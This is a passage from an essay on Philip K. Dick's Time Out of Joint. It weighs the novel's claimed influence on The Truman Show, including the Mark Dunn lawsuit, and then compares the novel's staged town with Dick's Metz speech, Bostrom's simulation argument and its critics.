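### Did Niccol know the novel?

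*The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, in its entry on *The Truman Show*, calls *Time Out of Joint* "an obvious ancestor" of the film. It says the same of *The Prisoner*, a British television series of 1967–1968 about a man held in a picturesque village. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek lists the novel among the film's predecessors in "Welcome to the Desert of the Real!", which *The South Atlantic Quarterly* published in spring 2002. Sabzian's *The Truman Show* reprints the passage. Žižek thinks the novel and the film both express a feeling that life in a Californian consumer paradise is staged, with the neighbours as extras. He doesn't say whether Niccol had read Dick. He also says the novel's town exists to keep its hero satisfied, without mentioning the missile strikes the hero predicts there.

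The bluntest claim comes from a Looper writer, who states in a heading that the film's creators "owe a debt" to Dick. As evidence, the writer briefly summarizes the novel and asks whether it sounds familiar.

The Truman Show resembles Dick's novel, but part of the resemblance came late in the film's development. Niccol set his first draft in a fake Manhattan, where Truman visited a prostitute. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes the change of setting to cost, and Niccol rewrote the story in a lighter tone under Weir's direction. The wholesome small town, the most obvious link with Dick and the basis of Žižek's comparison, was therefore not in the original idea. Weir or someone else on the production could have known the novel, so a debt is still possible, but the resemblance is weaker evidence that Niccol drew on it.

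Niccol says he had the idea almost from childhood, when, he told a BFI interviewer, a child has to think the world revolves around him. He denied that an episode of *The Twilight Zone* had inspired it. NZEdge's *Andrew Niccol's Truman Show 20 Years On* (2018), a summary of a *Vanity Fair* article, adds that he first thought of the counterfeit world and the constant recording, and only later of a television show to explain them. Dick said he had also started from a strange experience and found the explanation afterwards.

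Niccol also does not present himself as a reader of science fiction. In 2002 he told The Christian Science Monitor that he was "almost the last to know" that he was writing it, and NZ On Screen's *Andrew Niccol* quotes him making the same point in 2011. The Vice article calls him "a total SF geek" but gives no evidence in that passage. A writer's statements about his own originality deserve some caution, especially after a lawsuit. Still, none of these interviews mentions Dick, and nobody has produced a letter, a draft or a witness to show that Niccol had read him.

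Mark Dunn, a New York playwright, filed the lawsuit in federal court in June 1998 against Paramount, the producer Scott Rudin and Niccol. His play *Frank's Life*, about a man who unknowingly stars in a television show, ran off-off-Broadway from May to August 1992. According to Playbill's *Playwright Files Suits Against Makers of The Truman Show*, Dunn sent the play to Paramount that summer and the studio turned it down. Usborne (1998), in *Hollywood stole my life*, reported about 110 alleged similarities, among them a best friend who drinks beer with the hero and a controlling producer. A theatre critic who had admired the play saw the film and called to congratulate Dunn, assuming he had sold the play.

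The defence had a good answer on the dates. *Variety* obtained documents showing that Niccol had pitched the idea in May 1991, a year before the play opened, under the title *The Malcolm Show*. His one-page treatment already included the hidden cameras, the round-the-clock broadcast and a family of actors. In Playbill's *Playwright's Suit Against Truman Film Gets Response*, Dunn's lawyer replied that copyright does not protect a bare idea and that the treatment lacked the literary elements in dispute, and Dunn made much the same argument in Empire's *Truman Show Counter-Claims*. No court decided the dispute. Loeb & Loeb's *Mark Dunn v Paramount Pictures Corp Scott Rudin*, a notice from a law firm on the defence side, reports that the case "was favorably settled after mediation" but gives no terms.

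Dunn's case shows why resemblance alone is weak evidence of Dick's influence. Dunn had a long list of parallels and proof that his script had reached the studio, yet Niccol had evidently thought of the basic idea before Dunn's play was staged. The list of parallels with Dick's novel is shorter, and there is no proof that Niccol had encountered the book. Niccol's treatment has none of the novel's war, contest or lost memories.

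Other works come closer to *The Truman Show*. In Paul Bartel's short film *The Secret Cinema* (1966), a secretary slowly realises that most of the people she knows are helping to film her life with hidden cameras. Voice Media Group's article *The Truman Pilots*, from the summer of the film's release, includes it among the precedents and also covers *The Prisoner* and the French-Canadian comedy *Louis 19*, about a man whose life is televised day and night. The article does not mention Dick. A Looper article describes "Special Service" (1989), an episode of the revived *Twilight Zone* in which a man finds a camera behind his bathroom mirror and learns that the world has been watching him. Jim Carrey, who played Truman, said that he had been thinking about something similar two years before he saw the script. Since so many people had the idea, Niccol could have reached it without Dick. The present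 evidence supports calling *Time Out of Joint* a forerunner of *The Truman Show*, but not a source.

### After Truman

The film's influence is easier to trace than its sources. Weir recalled that the creator of *Big Brother*, who was planning that programme when the film came out, said seeing *Truman* made him think "we better get a move on". Joel Gold, a New York psychiatrist, and his brother Ian coined the term "Truman Show delusion" for the belief that one's life is a staged broadcast, because patients kept using the film to describe it. Joel Gold does not think the film caused the illness. He says people with such delusions have always felt controlled by the technology of their day. Gumm's fear when he hears his name over the headphones fits that pattern, although the voice he hears is real.

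Later film-makers more often put the false world inside a computer. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines feed people a simulation of the late twentieth century while their bodies lie in pods some two hundred years later. The critic for The Criterion Collection connects the film with Dick's general themes, and the false date is its closest resemblance to *Time Out of Joint*. Unlike Galouye's simulated people, those in the pods have bodies to return to when they wake.

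Olivia Wilde's *Don't Worry Darling* (2022) returns to the 1950s setting of Dick's novel. A housewife in a sunny company town discovers that it is a simulation and that her husband put her there without her consent. The town is both a nightmare and a wish, as Jameson said of Dick's, but here the wish is the husband's rather than hers.

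## From Dick's 1977 speech to the simulation argument, 1977 to 2026

### The speech at Metz

In a 1977 speech, Dick described the whole world as if a computer ran it, though no computer runs Old Town in *Time Out of Joint*. He gave the speech, "If You Find This World Bad, You Should See Some of the Others", at a science fiction convention in Metz, France. Open Culture's *Philip K. Dick Theorizes The Matrix in 1977* (2024) quotes its best-known sentence, in which he said that "we are living in a computer-programmed reality" and that our only clue to it comes when some variable changes and our reality alters. He added that such a change feels like déjà vu.

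The sentence is missing from the text of the speech in *The Shifting Realities of Philip K. Dick* (1995), a posthumous collection. A reader commenting on Open Culture's *Hear Philip K. Dick's Famous Metz Speech* (2021) says that much of the speech was cut at the last moment, and that the French translator read from a version with different cuts. Dick's speech as delivered evidently differed somewhat from what he had written.

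The printed text has the same idea in a more theological form. Dick calls God the Programmer-Reprogrammer, who produces a better present by changing something in the past. He compares us to a rich man who expects a new painting over his fireplace every day. When the servants run out of paintings, they secretly alter the one on the wall, and the man seems to remember a tree. Dick doubts that anyone could prove such changes, but he thinks people might notice traces of them. One of his examples is reaching for a bathroom light switch and finding that it is, and always has been, somewhere else.

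That is very nearly the light-cord scene from *Time Out of Joint*, and Dick used it at Metz two years before he told Platt that the incident had caused him to write the book. In the novel, Vic's habit is left over from a life that the army made him forget, but at Metz Dick attributed the habit to an earlier version of the present, which God had replaced.

Dick does not mention the novel in the speech. He offers as evidence *The Man in the High Castle* and *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*, whose police states he now believed he had remembered rather than invented. He talks of programming, but he is not describing a computer simulation in the modern sense. He wonders whether we are "real creatures in a manufactured quasi-world, a stage set", which describes Old Town better than anything inside a computer. He also defends God's secrecy, much as the managers of Old Town could have defended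 theirs. He argues that God has to stay hidden for the same reason that a scientist must not bias a calculation, and that "no sinister deception" is involved.

In another speech, *How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later* (1978), Dick recalled a Canadian student asking him to define reality in one sentence. He had answered, "Reality is that which, when you stop believing in it, doesn't go away." He again discusses *Flow My Tears* and *Ubik* but not *Time Out of Joint*, although the definition suits it well. When Gumm stops believing in Old Town, his house and Vic's store remain, and he loses only his beliefs about the date, the war and his family. The soft-drink stand fails the test because it vanishes even while Gumm still believes in it and is trying to buy a beer.

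But the definition doesn't distinguish a physical town from a simulated one, because a simulated wall would also stay put when someone stopped believing in it. Dick came closer to a computed world in "The Electric Ant", a story he retells in the same speech. Garson Poole learns that he is an android and that a punched tape in his chest produces his reality. He punches a new hole in the tape, and a flock of ducks flies through the room. When he cuts the tape, the world disappears for the other characters too. Dick admits that this makes no sense unless they were part of Poole's fantasy.

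### Bostrom's argument

Dick needed something to go wrong before he suspected that the world was false. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher then at Oxford, bases his argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) on the likely number of simulated people rather than on any sign that something is wrong.

Bostrom begins by assuming substrate-independence, the idea that a mind does not have to run on living cells. If a computer copied the processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to the individual synapse, it would have conscious experiences. He takes this as given, though many people would not. Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, thinks that simulated lives might be likely even if computers cannot be conscious, because a living brain could be supplied with false sensations, as in *The Matrix*.

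Bostrom then estimates that simulating one human mind would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations in total. (His inputs, 100 billion people living fifty years each, actually give about ten times as many, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. It could simulate all of this history in a small fraction of a second, so a civilisation with such computers could run an enormous number of ancestor-simulations if it wanted to.

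Bostrom concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives to reach a "posthuman" stage, with computing power of that order.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everybody with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reasoning behind this is a simple fraction:

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

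Here f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The product of f_P, f_I and N is the number of simulated histories for every original one, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the original. The number of people in each history cancels out because Bostrom assumes it is the same on average in simulated and original histories.

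If one civilisation in a hundred survives to become posthuman (f_P = 0.01), one in ten of those is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.1), and each interested civilisation runs a million (N = 1,000,000), there are 1,000 simulated histories for every original. f_sim is then 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. With f_P and N unchanged, f_sim would fall to a half if only one posthuman civilisation in ten thousand were interested.

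Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to turn the fraction of people living in simulations into a probability about oneself. If a fraction x of people like you live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, you should think the probability that you are is x. He compares this to carrying a stretch of junk DNA that has no outward signs. If 60% of people have it and you have never been tested, you should think it 60% likely that you have it.

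None of this proves that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three propositions. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he still gives the simulation hypothesis only a "substantial probability", without a number.

He also says in the FAQ that he came to the argument on a walk to the gym when he was a lecturer at Yale. He connected his doctoral work, on how our existence as observers affects what we can infer, with his separate thinking about future technology. He mentions neither Dick nor *Time Out of Joint* in the FAQ or the 2003 paper, although a still from *The Matrix* heads the FAQ. Critics and readers have drawn the link. Travis Diehl, whom Open Culture quotes from the magazine *Art Papers*, thinks that Dick's paranoia anticipated both *The Matrix* and Bostrom, but he is writing about Dick in general and not about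 this novel.

### Gumm's evidence and a simulated person's

Gumm finds a telephone book, hears his name on the radio and eventually drives out of town. Someone in one of Bostrom's simulations could not drive out and would probably find no such clues. Bostrom supposes that the operators could track what everyone inside believed and fill in the details of an object just before anyone examined it. If a person noticed an anomaly anyway, the operators could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene.

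The army has only a crude version of these powers. Its drugs leave Gumm with a faint memory of his first escape, and even if they erased that memory completely, Vic and Sammy would still remember what they have seen.

So a lack of anomalies is very weak evidence against a well-run simulation, and reports of anomalies are weak evidence for one. Bostrom attributes reported glitches to hallucination, bad memory, fraud and other "ordinary frailties of the human mind", and he thinks these would be the more likely explanation even if we were in a simulation. He would not find Dick's déjà vu convincing. Gumm reasons the same way about the voice in his headphones. A second witness such as Vic is a real check in Old Town, because the army cannot easily control what both men see, but would be much less useful in a simulation, where the same operators would control both.

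Bostrom allows that the simulation's operators could tell us about it, for example by opening a window in front of someone's eyes with a message that he was living in a computer simulation and an invitation to click for more information. Gumm's slip of paper marked SOFT-DRINK STAND is strangely similar, but it names only the stand that has disappeared.

Gumm could not have inferred from counting alone that Old Town was false. In the FAQ, Bostrom mentions in passing that one could construct a "Truman-Show-ification" argument along the same lines as his own. That argument would fail for Old Town, because a physical town needs builders, supplies and minders, and the novel has only one such town. If a world of a billion people contained a single false town of 1,600, someone with no other evidence should put the chance of living there at less than two in a million. The number of simulated people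 in Bostrom's argument is large only because a computer can run the same sort of history many times using few resources.

### A world for one person

Near the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers selective simulations, which fully simulate only a small group of people or a single person. Everybody else would be a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people don't notice. This is the closest he comes to Gumm's situation, though most of Gumm's neighbours are as conscious as he is. The scarecrows on Vic's bus are more like shadow-people. Bostrom also allows for operators who skip parts of a simulated person's life and fill the gap with false memories, much as the army gave Margo false memories of a marriage.

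Bostrom does not think we should expect to be in a simulation of this kind. An ancestor-simulation holds about 100 billion people and a "me-simulation" holds one, so me-simulations would have to be about 100 billion times as common before most simulated people lived in them. By the same arithmetic, simulated towns with 1,600 conscious residents would have to outnumber ancestor-simulations by more than sixty million to one. He adds that it is unclear how much less computing power a shadow-person would need than a real one, or whether something could behave exactly like a human being without having experiences.

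In the FAQ, Bostrom makes a partial exception for very prominent people, such as the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Simulators might prefer to run partial simulations of important people, so someone astonished by his own importance would have an extra reason to suspect that he was simulated. Bostrom calls this sort of reasoning murky, and it would have misled Gumm. He is far more important in the real 1990s than he seems to be in Old Town, so he would have had more reason to doubt the real world than Old Town.

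After reading an early version of Bostrom's paper, the American economist Robin Hanson wrote *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) to consider how people should behave in a world staged for somebody else. The paper refers to *The Truman Show*, *The Matrix* and other recent films but not to Dick's novel. Hanson imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, put on for one visitor from the future. If the visitor gets bored and wanders into the street, the program may erase the other guests and create passers-by instead, so the guests have good reason to keep the visitor amused and indoors. Hanson advises anyone who might be in a simulation to be entertaining, live more for today and keep famous people interested. He also thinks it reasonable to care less about strangers, who may be like film extras mumbling "peas and carrots".

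The army gave June Black a task similar to that of Hanson's guests. Vic returns to the town after Gumm has left, like a guest going back to the party after Hanson's visitor has gone. But Vic has a body and a wife outside, so he risks the town's closing rather than his own deletion. Hanson's advice about strangers would be terrible for Gumm, because the people he has never met are real and his forecasts keep many of them alive. Gumm also doesn't know, as Hanson's visitor does, that the party is for him.

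### Painted houses and simulated ones

In *Reality+* (2022), which Bostrom cites, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers argues that the objects around us, such as tables and trees, would be real even in a perfect simulation. The surprise would be that they consist of computation at some deeper level. Chalmers grants that we cannot know we are not in a simulation, but he does not think it follows that we know nothing about the world.

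This does not make Gumm's belief in the painted houses true. *Veridicalism and Scepticism* (Avnur 2023) discusses the general position that beliefs about ordinary objects are typically true even in a *global* sceptical scenario, such as one in which Descartes' demon deceives us about everything. Old Town is a local deception. Gumm learned the word "house" from buildings with rooms in them, and he lives in one. If he believes there are more of them farther off when there are only false fronts on scaffolding, he is mistaken, as he would be on a film set. He is mistaken about the year for the same reason, since the real calendar outside the town reads 1997.

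Someone who grew up inside a simulation would have learned the word "house" from simulated houses. They could still tell a simulated house from a simulated film set, and could also mistake one for the other.

### Objections to the argument

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, accuses Bostrom of trusting his evidence selectively. Bostrom relies on our knowledge of the physical limits of computers to show that vast numbers of simulations are possible. But to apply the indifference principle, he has to suppose that we have no evidence either way about whether we are simulated, and therefore none that we have real human hands. Birch asks how anyone could know about the computing power of planets but not about his own hands. If we are simulated, all our physics comes from inside the simulation, and the laws outside may be quite different.

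Bostrom replies that if we are not in a simulation, the evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds. If we are in one, he takes the third proposition to be true.

Birch had considered an earlier version of this reply, and his answer seems right. A simulated person can infer that at least one simulation exists, but not that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. For all he knows, his operators need a computer the size of a galaxy to run him alone, in which case f_sim could be close to zero.

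Gumm avoids this difficulty because some of his evidence, such as the *Time* cover, comes from outside the town. He would be in Birch's predicament if he had to use only the *Gazette* to work out how many false towns the army could afford.

David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, disputes the popular version of the argument. Musk has put the odds against our living in the original reality at a billion to one, which leaves out the possibility that nobody ever runs such simulations. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (Kipping, 2020) combines Bostrom's first two propositions into a single hypothesis, that there are no simulations, and gives it the same starting probability as the hypothesis that there are. If there are S simulated realities and one original, the chance that we are simulated is then ½ × S/(S + 1), which stays below 50% however large S becomes. The result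 barely changes when Kipping accounts for the fact that we have not yet made any such simulations. If we ever did, the hypothesis that there are none would be false, and the probability that we are simulated would rise to near certainty.

Kipping gets his 50% from the even split he starts with, and he has no independent evidence about what other civilisations do. Bostrom divides his belief roughly evenly among three possibilities, which would put the figure at about a third, so Kipping has refuted Musk more than Bostrom. Neither Kipping nor Birch argues from Dick's novel. Kipping's examples of older doubts about reality are Plato's cave and the butterfly dream in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*.

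The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that a simulation of our universe is nearly impossible on physical grounds. Bostrom answers that Vazza assumes a complete simulation, whereas the operators would need to simulate only enough to convince the people inside. In Dick's novel, the Seabees built Old Town on the same principle.

In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected that most programs capable of simulating a life would produce experiences much poorer and more chaotic than ours, so the order in our experience is evidence that we are not simulated. One could reply that the operators would want their world to make sense, but Schwarz answers that we have no right to assume anything about their aims, or even that there are any operators. This answer works less well against Bostrom, who is counting simulations that somebody runs deliberately to recreate human history. Gumm sees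 a drinks stand turn into a slip of paper, which is more like what Schwarz expects of a simulation. A badly written program might well produce such an event, but Gumm's town is a physical place built by the army.
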